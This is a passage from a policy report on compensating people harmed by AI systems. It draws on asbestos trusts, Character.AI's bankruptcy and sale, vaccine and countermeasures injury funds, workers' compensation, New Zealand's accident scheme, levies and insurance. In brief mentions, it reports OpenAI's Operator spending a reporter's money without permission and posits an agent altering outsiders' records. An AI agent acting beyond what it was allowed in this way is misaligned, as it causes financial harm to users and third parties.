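1. The company funds the trust, usually with cash, insurance money, its own shares and a promise of future payments. The trust must be able to take a majority of the shares in circumstances the plan specifies.
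2. The court appoints a representative to argue for the people who will claim later.
3. At least 75 percent of the present claimants who vote must approve the plan.
4. The court orders everyone with an asbestos claim, present or future, to seek payment from the trust and not from the company.

Because the trust can own shares, victims benefit if the company recovers, as they would not after a free-and-clear sale.

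A trust usually sets a standard value for each disease. It then pays a proportion of that value, called the payment percentage:

payment percentage = expected assets ÷ expected value of all claims, present and future

The statute requires reasonable assurance that the trust will treat similar present and future claims in much the same way. A trust therefore has to hold back money for people who are not yet ill, even though sick people are already claiming it.

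Suppose the agent in the example also altered the records of a second group of outsiders, who discover $80 million in losses three years later. The developer has $25 million to pay its unsecured creditors.

| Millions of dollars | Pay out everything at once | Hold money back |
|---|---|---|
| First outsiders (owed 80) | 13.3 | 8.7 |
| Deployers and suppliers (owed 70) | 11.7 | 7.6 |
| Later outsiders (owed 80) | 0 | 8.7 |
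| Payout per dollar, first claimants | 16.7 cents | 10.9 cents |
| Payout per dollar, later claimants | 0 cents | 10.9 cents |

This works only if the forecast is right. If the later losses came to $160 million, the $8.7 million reserve would pay 5.4 cents on the dollar. If they came to only $20 million, the trust could give everyone 14.7 cents by topping up its earlier payments. Trusts commonly top up past payments when they raise their percentage, but they don't ask for money back when they lower it. So it is safer to start too low, although people dying of mesothelioma may not live to see the top-up.

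### What the trusts have paid

The Manville trust began paying claims in 1988, before section 524(g) existed. At first it paid the full settlement value of each claim, roughly in order of arrival. Its planners had expected no more than about 100,000 claims in total, but more than that arrived within about two years. By 1990 the trust had nearly run out of cash, and a court halted most payments.

When regular payments resumed in 1995, the trust paid 10 percent of each claim's value. It cut this to 5 percent in 2001, raised it to 7.5 percent in 2008 and later cut it again. In the mid-2020s the figure was 5.1 percent. The trust's standard value for mesothelioma is $350,000, so a patient would receive $17,850. The trust has paid roughly $5 billion, but the earliest claimants got their settlements in full, while later claimants with the same diseases got a tenth or less.

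Most other trusts have paid a larger share of each claim's value. The US Government Accountability Office, in *Asbestos Injury Compensation* (2011), found that trusts paid between 1.1% and 100%, with a median of 25%. It counted about $17.5 billion paid on 3.3 million claims between 1988 and 2010, or about $5,300 per claim. Many workers handled several companies' products and can claim from several trusts, so this average understates what one person receives. But someone harmed by an AI agent will often have only one developer to claim from.

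A bankruptcy can pay people in full if there is enough money. A. H. Robins, which made a contraceptive device called the Dalkon Shield, filed in 1985 after the device had injured many women. The court estimated the claims at $2.475 billion, and a larger drug company provided most of that sum when it bought Robins. The trust that paid the claims finished with a surplus and shared it among the claimants. Robins had a rich buyer, and the number of women who had used the device was no longer growing, because it had been off the market for more than a decade when the court made its estimate.

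### Purdue Pharma and claims against other people

When a bankrupt company can't fully pay the people it injured, people connected with it may have money that could help. Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid painkiller OxyContin, filed for bankruptcy in 2019. Members of the Sackler family, who owned it, had taken about $11 billion out of the company over the preceding decade or so. They offered to contribute up to $6 billion if the court would block opioid lawsuits against them, including those by people who had not agreed to the deal.

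In *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that bankruptcy courts cannot block victims' claims against people who have not filed for bankruptcy unless the victims consent. The Sacklers, who had owned Purdue, wanted much the same protection as a bankrupt debtor without filing for bankruptcy or making most of their own assets available to creditors. The majority noted that Congress had allowed such orders in asbestos cases, which suggested that it had not allowed them generally. The dissenting justices warned that victims would lose the settlement and have to sue the family separately, and that the first to win might take everything.

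So far the ruling has not had that result. In 2025 the parties agreed on a new plan worth up to $7.4 billion, of which the Sackler family would pay up to $6.5 billion over 15 years. A bankruptcy judge approved it that November. Creditors who don't release the Sacklers can still sue them. Most of the money is for state and local governments, and individual victims were to share roughly $850 million. The Associated Press reported estimates that each person who qualified would receive about $8,000 or $16,000 before legal fees.

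The Sacklers raised their offer after they lost the power to bind people who refused it, which is some evidence against the dissent's prediction. But they faced many lawsuits and had billions of dollars to lose. An investor or a cloud provider with a weaker connection to an AI failure might refuse to contribute and instead defend itself in court. The ruling left open what counts as consent, and lower courts disagree about whether a creditor who never replies to a notice has given it.

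### Character.AI's lawsuits and its losses

Character.AI runs an app where people talk to chatbots that play characters. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Other families also sued, and Engadget's *Character.AI and Google settle with families in teen suicide and self-harm lawsuits* listed suits in Florida, Colorado, Texas and New York. Google, which had rehired Character.AI's founders, was also a defendant. In January 2026 the two companies agreed in principle to settle (Fortune, 2026). The same week, Kentucky sued Character.AI, the first suit by a state over harm from a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026).

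The bankruptcy is useful evidence about what an injury claim is worth once an AI developer has run out of money, but not about harm without negligence. These families alleged that the company was at fault, and they settled before any court could decide whether it was. They also sued over harm to users, who had accepted the company's terms, rather than harm to outsiders.

Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* put its debts at more than $50 million, and Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026) put its assets at between $50 million and $100 million. The company partly blamed its legal costs and possible liabilities, but it had never made a profit. According to the chief executive's court declaration, first reported by 404 Media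 and relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month, while computing alone cost $13.8 million a month in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025. In August 2026 the company was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

Character.ai's lawsuits also made it hard to sell. The company had approached 28 potential buyers and received one offer, which it could not use (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers*). Its banker said that litigation and regulatory trouble had deterred bidders. This supports the usual argument for selling a bankrupt business free of old claims, though the company's monthly losses probably deterred bidders too.

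Disney offered $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of Character.AI's technology and for certain legal claims the company held, but it did not want the app. Egypt Independent reported that Disney had also hired Character.AI's chief executive and other staff, on whom the creditors had no claim.

### The states' conditions and the auction

Two days after the filing, 39 states and the District of Columbia told the court that any sale had to protect children and users' privacy. They set nine conditions for a buyer of the platform and its data. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the form of contract the company published in November included none of them.

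On November 14 the company chose an opening bidder for the platform, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had been formed the day before. It offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take on certain liabilities. *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (Illinois Attorney General, 2026) set out the objections of 42 attorneys general. The deal covered the chats of more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, and did not limit what the buyer could do with the chats. The attorneys general asked the court to reject the bidder and to keep children's chats and other sensitive data out of any sale. They also wanted to exclude models trained on such data, according to Jones's *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (2026). According to Harrison Dupré's *Bankrupt Chatbot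 Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026), the judge accepted the opening bid on condition that the company name the bidder's backer, which turned out to be the investment firm Octave Advisors.

Protecting users can reduce what injured people receive. If an insolvent company has to leave data out of the sale or destroy a model, it has less to sell and its creditors have less to share. A family that is owed money benefits financially from a higher price, even if the buyer is partly paying for a dead child's conversations.

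Smirks and Pangs won the auction on December 1. The company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) valued the winning bid at over $32 million in cash and other consideration, and promised that no accounts of users under 18 would go to the buyer. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) gave the cash part separately. The published prices differ because they cover different things:

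| Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $10 million | The cash in the opening bid for the platform |
| $24.7 million | The cash in the winning bid for the platform |
| Over $32 million | The whole winning bid for the platform, including the part that is not cash |
| $20 million | Disney's separate purchase |

As of December 5, neither sale was final. The judge was due to consider both on December 7 and 8, and the company expected to complete them at the end of the month.

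### What is left for the families

The two sales would bring in $44.7 million in cash, against stated debts of more than $50 million. But the company must pay the costs of the bankruptcy before those debts. If it kept losing money at August's rate from its filing until December 31, it would use up another $21 million to $24 million. That would leave at most about 47 cents for each dollar of debt, before paying lawyers, bankers or any secured lender. This estimate is rough because the company may have had other cash and may have cut its losses, and Disney had already paid it $7.5 million, which might count towards the $20 million. The stated debts may also leave out lawsuits that nobody has yet valued.

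The non-cash part of the winning bid may not help the families. The News International reported that the buyer would take over 58 contracts for servers and AI infrastructure. A bankrupt company generally has to make sure a supplier's arrears are paid before it can transfer the supplier's contract. A supplier the buyer wants to keep can therefore collect everything it is owed, unlike an injured person with an unsecured claim.

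It is still unclear how the court will treat the families. Bot Mutiny found nothing about this in the early filings it reviewed. Jones reported that Garcia's case was settled and dismissed in October, the month of the bankruptcy, but the companies have not disclosed the terms of the settlements. If Google or an insurer paid, the bankruptcy may not affect that family. If Character.AI still owes the money, the family is ordinarily an unsecured creditor for the agreed sum. Any unsettled claim that goes to trial would be heard in an ordinary federal court, because federal law does not let bankruptcy judges try injury and death claims.

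None of them could easily get compensation from the buyer. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, reported that the buyer's contract requires a court order freeing it from liability for "any user interactions" before the sale closes. Families who have not already released Google from their claims have a better chance of compensation from Google. After the Purdue ruling, the court could not extinguish those claims in exchange for a contribution from Google, as the Sacklers had wanted in their own case.

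### Harm that appears after the sale

Some of Character.AI's users may not yet know that it harmed them, and others may suffer harm later from their past use. Suppose a 13-year-old formed a damaging attachment to a chatbot in 2025 and becomes seriously ill in 2029. By then the buyer will have its protection, and the old company will probably have paid out whatever it had.

She might even lose her claim before she falls ill. The federal appeals court that covers Delaware, where Character.AI filed, ruled in 2010 on the claim of a woman who had bought building materials containing asbestos in 1977. The seller went bankrupt in 1997, and she developed mesothelioma about a decade later. The court held that her claim arose when the product exposed her to harm, not when she became ill, so the bankruptcy could in principle end it. Whether it did depended on whether she had received fair notice, as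 in the General Motors case. It is hard to see what notice would be fair to a child with no symptoms. Even if a court let the child sue, she would still need a defendant able to pay.

Asbestos victims have a representative and a reserve because Congress required them. No equivalent statute covers AI, although judges have sometimes appointed representatives for future victims of other products. According to Jones, officials in the Character.AI case appointed a consumer privacy ombudsman, whose job is to advise the court on personal data, not to argue for reserving some of the sale money. The attorneys general also complained that the company had told bidders about its safety failures and possible legal trouble without telling the court or the users. If so, bidders could adjust their offers for harm that was hidden from the people who might suffer it, and those people could not ask for a reserve.

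A reserve for AI harm would also be much harder to calculate. Manville's planners had decades of medical research and still badly underestimated the number of claims. Nobody has comparable data on harm from chatbots, or from an agent that leaves faults in other people's software.

Character.AI also had much less time to work them out. Manville spent about six years in bankruptcy while its factories kept earning money, and its trust could take shares and a portion of future profits. Character.AI planned to finish its sales in eleven weeks because it was losing money every day. At the rate it lost money in August, a three-month delay to study future injuries would cost $24 million to $27 million, more than half the cash from both sales.

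## No-fault compensation programmes

A no-fault fund collects money in advance, from people who carry on a risky activity or from taxpayers, and pays victims whether or not anyone was careless. Victims are not limited to sharing whatever one company has left, as they are in a bankruptcy.

Anyone designing such a fund has to make five choices:

- what kind of event qualifies
- how a victim shows that the activity caused the harm
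- which losses the fund pays for, and how much
- who puts the money in
- whether victims may still sue

A fund's design choices affect one another. A fund that accepts weaker evidence of causation will need more money, and a fund that bars lawsuits should pay claimants enough to make up for losing the right to sue.

### How a vaccine claim works

In the late 1970s and 1980s, so many Americans sued over childhood vaccines that some manufacturers left the market and others raised their prices, according to KFF's *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026). Congress feared shortages. In 1986 it created the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, which limits lawsuits against manufacturers and pays injured people from a public fund. The Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026) sets out the process:

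1. Manufacturers pay a tax of 75 cents on each dose of a covered vaccine, and the money goes into a trust fund.
2. An injured person files a petition against the Secretary of Health and Human Services. The manufacturer is not involved.
3. Government medical staff review the records, and the government may concede the claim, settle it or contest it.
4. One of eight special masters, court officers who work much like judges, decides any claim still in dispute.
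5. The trust fund pays the award. It usually pays the petitioner's lawyer too, even if the petition fails.
6. The petitioner accepts the judgment, or rejects it and sues.

Much of the programme's advantage over a lawsuit comes from its table of injuries. For each of 16 vaccines, the table lists injuries and the period in which the first symptoms must appear. If a child develops a severe brain illness within three days of a whooping cough vaccination, and the illness meets the table's definition, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it, and the family doesn't have to explain how. The government can defeat the presumption only by proving another cause, such as a stroke.

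People whose injury is not listed in the table, or appeared too late to qualify under it, can still win compensation if they show that the vaccine more likely than not caused the injury. They need a medical theory, a logical sequence of cause and effect, and plausible timing.

Awards cover medical care and lost earnings, plus up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. The estate of someone who died receives $250,000. Congress has not raised either figure since 1986, though prices have roughly tripled. The programme excludes most minor injuries by requiring that the effects have lasted more than six months, unless the victim died or needed both a hospital stay and surgery.

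The right to reject an award and sue is limited. The 1986 act generally bars claims over unavoidable side effects, and the Supreme Court held in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011) that the act bars all design-defect claims against vaccines. Someone injured by a contaminated batch can still have a good case, but someone injured by a properly made vaccine with proper warnings has little chance of winning in court. In practice, the fund is therefore the only source of compensation for residual losses.

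### What the vaccine programme has paid

The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), which runs the programme, reports in *Data & Statistics* (2026) that people had filed about 30,100 petitions by August 1, 2026. Of the 26,670 petitions decided, 13,310 led to compensation, almost exactly half. The fund had paid out about $5.7 billion, including roughly $650 million for lawyers.

Petitioners have won compensation more often in recent years. Of the petitions filed between 2006 and 2024 that have been resolved, 74 percent led to compensation. That is about two people compensated for every million doses distributed. About 60 percent of compensation comes through settlements in which the government has not accepted that the vaccine caused the injury, so compensation doesn't always mean that the vaccine was the cause.

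An average case takes two to three years. Congress evidently hoped cases would move faster, since the law lets petitioners withdraw and go to court after 240 days without a decision. New petitions per year rose by 62 percent between 2015 and 2025, but the law still allows only eight special masters. More than 3,400 petitions were pending in September 2025.

The programme also handles smaller injuries than it used to. Influenza vaccine now accounts for most petitions, and in 2017 the government added shoulder injuries from badly placed needles to the table. The average award fell from about $926,000 in the 2000 fiscal year to about $138,000 in 2025, while lawyers' share of what the fund paid out rose from 4 percent to 31 percent. A small claim can take as much legal work as a large one, which would matter a great deal to a fund that compensates people when AI agents misspend a few hundred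 dollars at a time.

### Why the injury table has to be narrow

The presumption of causation works only if few people would have had the injury anyway. Suppose one child in a million develops a certain illness each week, and a vaccine causes one extra case per million children in the week after the injection. If the table allows one week for symptoms to appear, the fund will pay for two cases per million children, one of which the vaccine caused. If the table allows ten weeks, the fund will pay for eleven cases, which raises its costs more than fivefold, but the vaccine will still have caused only one.

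Autism is the extreme case, because it is common and large studies have found no link to vaccines. Thousands of families filed autism claims with the programme in the 2000s. The special masters rejected the test cases, and the programme dismissed more than 4,300 petitions in the 2011 and 2012 fiscal years, most of them for autism.

KFF Health News reported in *Inside the High-Stakes Battle Over Vaccine Injury Compensation* that the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., has suggested adding autism to the vaccine injury table, or broadening the definitions of two brain conditions so that autism cases could qualify. In The Regulatory Review's *Stress-Testing Proposals to Add Autism to the VICP* (2026), Peter Grossi, who teaches law at the University of Pennsylvania, estimates that covering only "profound" autism would require more than $30 billion a year in awards. The trust fund holds about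 $4.7 billion, and Grossi calculates that compensating even 2 to 5 percent of those cases would exhaust it.

Kennedy could make such a change only through formal rulemaking, including 180 days for public comment, and an advisory commission would have to review the proposal. But his department dismissed half of the commission's members in January 2026. Other changes have had less effect on who can claim. The government's disease-control agency now leaves some childhood vaccinations to a joint decision by doctor and family, but a spokesperson said that the programme still covers them (Bloomberg Government, *New US Vaccine Guidance for Kids Raises Risk for Injury Program*). In October the department announced a new research clinic, better monitoring and payments to doctors who report suspected side effects (Alvarado, 2026, *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting*).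 More reports may well lead to more petitions.

### The countermeasures programme

People injured by Covid-19 vaccines have to use a different federal scheme, the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program. It covers vaccines, drugs and devices used against a declared public health emergency. Congress created the programme in 2005, when it gave the makers of these products almost complete immunity from lawsuits, and funds it from the ordinary budget.

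Claimants must file within a year of receiving the product and show a serious injury. For Covid-19 products, no injury table is in force, so claimants must provide "compelling, reliable, valid, medical and scientific evidence" that the product directly caused the injury. Agency staff decide the claim without a hearing, and the programme doesn't pay for a lawyer. It pays medical bills that nobody else has covered, part of the claimant's lost income, and a death benefit.

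Very few people have received anything. HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026) gives these totals for June 1:

| Claims | Number |
|---|---|
| Filed since the programme began | 14,760 |
| Still waiting for a decision | 6,756 |
| Denied: medical records missing | 3,081 |
| Denied: filed too late | 2,673 |
| Denied: not enough proof, or no covered injury | 1,682 |
| Denied: product not covered or not specified | 419 |
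| Found eligible | 149 |
| Paid so far | 90 |

The strict standard of proof explains only part of this. Nearly three quarters of the denials were for missing records or missed deadlines, so they reveal little about whether the product had injured anyone. A lawyer could have helped many of these claimants file on time with the right documents. Of the 1,831 claims that staff decided on the evidence, 8 percent succeeded.

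The programme was also much too small for a pandemic. According to GAO's *Medical Countermeasures Injury Compensation*, published in December 2024, it had received 491 claims in its first decade and had four staff when Covid-19 arrived. It then received more than 13,000 claims. Those that reached medical review took 24 months on average, partly because there was little research on such new products. Claimants could ask for reconsideration, but they could not submit more documents with the request or appeal to a court afterwards. The programme had reviewed 392 of these requests and reversed its decision on three.

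KFF counted 81 payments, 60 of them for less than $10,000. Three large payments made up about $10 million of the total, which was just over $13 million.

KFF also calculates that the older vaccine programme has compensated 1.89 petitions per million doses, while the newer one has found 0.14 Covid-19 vaccine claims per million doses eligible. This difference of about thirteenfold is large, but it overstates how much more generous the older programme is, because many of its awards are for sore shoulders and thousands of the newer programme's claims are undecided. The health department planned to propose an injury table for Covid-19 products in November 2026 and take comments until January 2027, according to CIDRAP's *HHS seeks to add COVID-19 countermeasure injuries to federal compensation program*. The proposal would come almost six years after the first mass vaccinations. An AI fund that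 required conclusive research on each new kind of failure could be just as slow.

### The bargain behind workers' compensation

A nineteenth-century factory worker who lost a hand in a machine had to prove the employer's negligence to get compensation. Even then, the employer could often defeat the claim by showing that the worker had also been careless, had accepted the known dangers of the job, or had been hurt by a fellow worker's mistake.

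Germany introduced compulsory accident insurance for workers in 1884, and most American states passed workers' compensation laws between 1911 and 1920. Under these laws, the employer pays for injuries at work regardless of who was at fault. In exchange, the worker gives up the right to sue the employer for negligence, a restriction lawyers call the exclusive remedy. In *New York Central Railroad v. White* (1917), the US Supreme Court upheld New York's law partly because both sides had received something in return for what they lost.

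American workers' compensation schemes typically pay for medical care and about two thirds of lost wages, up to a limit. They pay nothing for pain and suffering. Employers finance them by buying insurance or, if they are large enough, by paying claims themselves. Premiums are higher in dangerous industries, and an employer with a bad accident record often pays more than its competitors.

The worker has to show that the injury arose out of the job and happened in the course of it. That is usually easy for a crushed hand and much harder for a disease with several possible causes. For this reason, Congress eventually created a presumption that mining caused a coal miner's black lung disease if the miner had worked in coal mines for at least ten years, unless someone proves otherwise.

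Workers' compensation protects only the employer from lawsuits. Asbestos workers could not sue the shipyards that employed them, so they sued Johns-Manville and other asbestos manufacturers. Similarly, a warehouse worker hurt by an AI-controlled robot could claim workers' compensation from the warehouse and still sue the company that developed the AI system. The developer has paid nothing into the scheme, so there is no obvious reason to protect it.

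### New Zealand's accident scheme

New Zealand extended the idea to almost everyone. A royal commission led by the judge Owen Woodhouse recommended in 1967 that the whole community share the cost of accidents, and the scheme began in 1974. A public body, the Accident Compensation Corporation, now covers residents and tourists for nearly all physical injuries from accidents, whether at work, on the road, at home or during sport.

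The scheme pays for treatment and rehabilitation. Someone who cannot work receives 80 percent of their previous earnings after the first week, up to a limit, and someone with a permanent impairment may also get a lump sum. In return, people cannot sue for compensation for an injury the scheme covers, though they can still seek exemplary (punitive) damages.

Several groups share the cost. Workers pay about 1.75 percent of their earnings, up to a limit, and employers pay around 0.7 percent of wages on average, with higher rates in riskier industries. Motorists pay through petrol and vehicle licences, and the government pays for people without jobs. The corporation accepts about two million claims a year in a country of just over five million people, and spends more than NZ$6 billion on them. In the year to June 2024 it ran a deficit of about NZ$7 billion, largely because it raised its estimate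 of the future cost of existing claims. It could absorb this because it can raise its levies and has large investments.

Even this scheme has to exclude some losses, and some of the results are harsh. A carpenter who damages her spine in a fall gets 80 percent of her earnings, but if she loses the use of her legs to an illness, she normally has to rely on ordinary welfare benefits, which are much lower. Mental injuries qualify only in some cases, such as when they result from a physical injury, a sexual crime or a traumatic event at work. Lost property and money do not qualify, so the outsiders in the example would get nothing from the scheme but would keep their right to sue.

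### How the four programmes compare

| | Vaccine programme | Countermeasures programme | US workers' compensation | New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Lasting injury or death after a listed vaccine | Serious injury or death from an emergency product | Injury arising from work | Nearly any accidental injury |
| Causation | Presumed for injuries on the table, otherwise more likely than not | Strong scientific evidence, except for a few injuries on tables | A link to the job | An accident caused the injury |
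| Payment | Care, lost earnings, up to $250,000 for pain and suffering | Unpaid medical bills, part of lost earnings, death benefit | Care and about two thirds of wages | Care and 80 percent of earnings |
| Finance | Tax on each dose | Federal budget | Employers | Levies on workers, employers and motorists, plus general taxes |
| Right to sue | After using the programme, but rarely over side effects | Almost none | Against others, but not the employer | Not for injuries the scheme covers |

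All of these programmes depend on a limit to the injuries they cover and a test of causation that an official can apply at reasonable cost. The limit can be broad if the test is easy. New Zealand can cover millions of accidents because a doctor can usually tell an injury such as a broken leg from an illness. Causation is much harder to judge for vaccines, so the vaccine programme lists a few injuries and a short period after vaccination in which each must appear.

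### AI harms that a fund could recognise

An unauthorised payment by an AI agent is one of the easier cases for a no-fault programme. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, recounts how OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a newspaper reporter's money on eggs without permission, although OpenAI had designed it to ask first. The bank has a record of the amount, and the agent's log should show whether the user approved the purchase. A payment that the log attributes to an agent almost certainly came from one, so there would be hardly any claims for losses that an agent didn't cause. Haykel suggests starting with a trial fund for financial agents that covers unauthorised transactions above a minimum size, which would probably exclude the reporter's eggs.

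Deleted records could also qualify if the log shows that an agent deleted them, although their value might be disputed. Physical injuries from robots and driverless vehicles could qualify too, as they closely resemble the accidents New Zealand already covers. *Bridging Liability Gaps in the Age of AI* (Tran, 2025) instead proposes a state-backed fund for harm from officially supervised tests.

For these harms, a fund would solve one of the outsider's main problems, because they wouldn't have to show whether the developer, the deployer or the bank had made the decisive mistake, or whether any of them had. They would still have to show that an AI agent covered by the fund had caused the loss, and for that they would need the log, which belongs to someone else. The countermeasures programme has turned away thousands of people over missing records, even though most of them could ask their own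 doctors for copies. An AI fund would need the power to make deployers keep their logs and hand them over.

A fund that covered users would also have to watch for false claims. If an agent buys shares and the price falls, the user has a reason to say the purchase was unauthorised, which they wouldn't have if the price had risen. A fund only for outsiders would largely avoid this problem, since outsiders don't give the agent instructions.

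Other AI harms would be very difficult to cover with a fund. Depression among teenagers is common and has many causes, so a table that presumed a chatbot was responsible whenever a heavy user became depressed would mostly pay for cases the chatbot had nothing to do with. A family might still prove its case in court with years of messages, but a fund is supposed to avoid such slow and expensive inquiries. A victim of hacking knows that someone broke in but often cannot tell whether the attacker used AI, and a fund that paid every victim would become an insurer against cybercrime in general. Faults that an agent leaves in software may not appear for years, long after a filing deadline like the countermeasures programme's has passed.

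Haykel also points out that nobody has enough data on agent failures to set contributions or payments accurately. This is a serious difficulty for the easy cases too, and the example shows what can go wrong even when the forecast is exactly right.

### A 1 percent levy

If a law made the AI industry pay 1 percent of its $3 billion revenue into a fund for failures like the one in the example, it would raise $30 million a year. That equals the expected loss from a one-in-four chance of losing $120 million.

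If the fund collected the levy on the first day of each year and the agent failed in the first year, there would be $30 million to meet $120 million of claims. Everyone would get 25 cents on the dollar, and the fund would be empty. The results improve if the first failure comes later:

| First failure | Chance | Money in the fund | Paid per dollar, all victims | Paid per dollar, outsiders only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
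| Year 1 | 25% | $30 million | 25 cents | 37.5 cents |
| Year 2 | 19% | $60 million | 50 cents | 75 cents |
| Year 3 | 14% | $90 million | 75 cents | $1 |
| Year 4 | 11% | $120 million | $1 | $1 |

The fund has about a 58 percent chance of facing a failure before it can pay all the victims in full. Limiting the fund to outsiders reduces that chance to about 44 percent but leaves the deployers to insure themselves.

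Barring victims from suing would be unwise while the fund is short of money. Suppose the developer is strictly liable and the fund pays 25 cents on the dollar in the first year. If victims can also claim the unpaid $90 million in the developer's bankruptcy, they share the $25 million available there with suppliers who are owed $30 million, and end up with about 41 cents on the dollar. If the fund is their exclusive remedy, they get only 25 cents, and the developer keeps its $60 million. Under negligence law, victims would lose nothing from the bar in this case, because they would have no claim anyway. The US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund combines a fund with liability. It pays victims when those responsible for a spill cannot or will not pay, then tries to recover the money from them.

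Even a fund that survived its first few years would be certain to run out of money eventually if it earned no interest, however large it had grown. It gains $30 million in three years out of four and loses $90 million in the other, so its average gain is zero. To last, it has to charge more than the expected loss.

Vaccine injuries are much easier to finance than AI harms, because they mostly happen independently of one another, whereas an AI model can fail for all its customers in the same week. If the $30 million came from about 300 unrelated losses of $100,000 each, the total would be within about $3.5 million of that figure in 19 years out of 20, and a modest reserve would be enough. The vaccine fund has also had almost four decades to build up its reserve, which would now cover about fifteen years of spending. In 2025 the reserve earned more in interest ($169 million) than the tax brought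 in ($131 million). Congress also helped the fund early on by paying for injuries from before October 1988 out of the ordinary budget.

A 2 percent levy would fill the AI fund in two years, so only a failure in the first year would leave it short. The levy could then return to a lower rate. But a levy on revenue applies the same rate to a company whose model drafts letters as to one whose agents move money, and it collects nothing from a developer that gives its model away. It also does little to reward care, unlike a premium based on a developer's accident record.

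The fund could also borrow. After a failure in the first year, a $90 million loan would let it pay every victim in full. Repaying the loan would take the next three years' levies, even without interest. The fund would have no money of its own during those years, and there is a 58 percent chance that the agent would fail again in that time.

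## Insurance, industry pools and state guarantees for very large losses

A fund that relies on a yearly levy has little money if the first failure comes early. An insurer can pay on the first day of a policy, because it has its own capital and collects premiums from other kinds of business. For accidents too large for one insurer, the nuclear and oil industries also collect money afterwards from companies that were not involved. Governments sometimes promise to pay part of the rest.

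### Losses that arrive together

Suppose an insurer covers all 100 deployers in the example for their own losses and for anything they owe to outsiders. A failure costs $1.2 million per deployer on average, and the chance of failure each year is one in four, so the insurer expects to pay $30 million a year.

If the failures were independent, like house fires in different towns, about 25 deployers would claim in a typical year, and the insurer could be 99 percent sure of paying everyone if it had about $42 million available. But all the deployers use the same agent, so it fails for all of them together. The insurer pays nothing in three years out of four and $120 million in the other. It therefore needs $90 million beyond the expected loss of $30 million, instead of $12 million. Its investors want a return on that money, which at 10 percent a year adds $9 million to the premiums instead of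 $1.2 million.

Insurers normally reduce their risk by selling more policies, but this works poorly if the losses are correlated. Let σ be the standard deviation of one firm's yearly loss, a measure of how far it tends to stray from the average. Let n be the number of firms, and ρ the correlation between any two firms' losses. The standard deviation of the average loss per firm is then

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n)

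In the example σ is about $520,000, and the expected loss per firm is $300,000.

| Correlation between firms | Standard deviation, 100 firms | Standard deviation, 10,000 firms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $52,000 | $5,200 |
| 0.1 | $172,000 | $164,000 |
| 1 | $520,000 | $520,000 |

Even with a correlation of 0.1, which sounds small, the insurer gains almost nothing by going from 100 customers to 10,000.

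AI losses could easily be correlated. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024), a study from the Institute for Law & AI and its partners, points out that if only a few companies develop the leading models, one model's failure may affect many applications. The law firm Fasken (2025) reports that insurers worry about one failure causing losses for thousands of policyholders at once.

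An insurer can offset some of this risk by also covering unrelated risks such as hurricanes, which an AI failure doesn't make more likely. According to Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits*, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company's agent, but not an upstream failure that caused a thousand losses at once. A thousand losses of $400 million would total $400 billion. For comparison, the faulty CrowdStrike software update of July 2024, which did not involve AI, caused an estimated $10 billion of damage worldwide.

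### What insurers cover and exclude

Many ordinary business policies neither mention nor exclude AI, because insurers wrote them before they had thought about it. Insurers call this "silent" cover, and some are now trying to end it.

Verisk, whose ISO unit writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes them. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation, from a general liability policy. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and the third excludes injuries and damage from product liability cover. The forms define generative AI as a trained machine-learning system that can create content or responses,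 including code, according to Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. Most AI agents would probably fit that definition.

The insurer W.R. Berkley has written a much wider exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional mistakes. It would bar claims over any actual or alleged use of AI, even if AI was a minor part of the product. AIG also asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims but told them it had no immediate plans to do so.

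It isn't clear how many insurers are using these exclusions. In July 2026 Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO forms, told Insurance Journal that he didn't know. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, expected insurers to adopt some version quickly in most kinds of policy, but thought other insurers might cover AI for an extra premium. In September two researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, published a study of insurers' regulatory filings. They found that most insurers had stated no position on AI, as Hinton (2026) reports in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*. Customers of those insurers may not learn whether they have cover until they make a claim.

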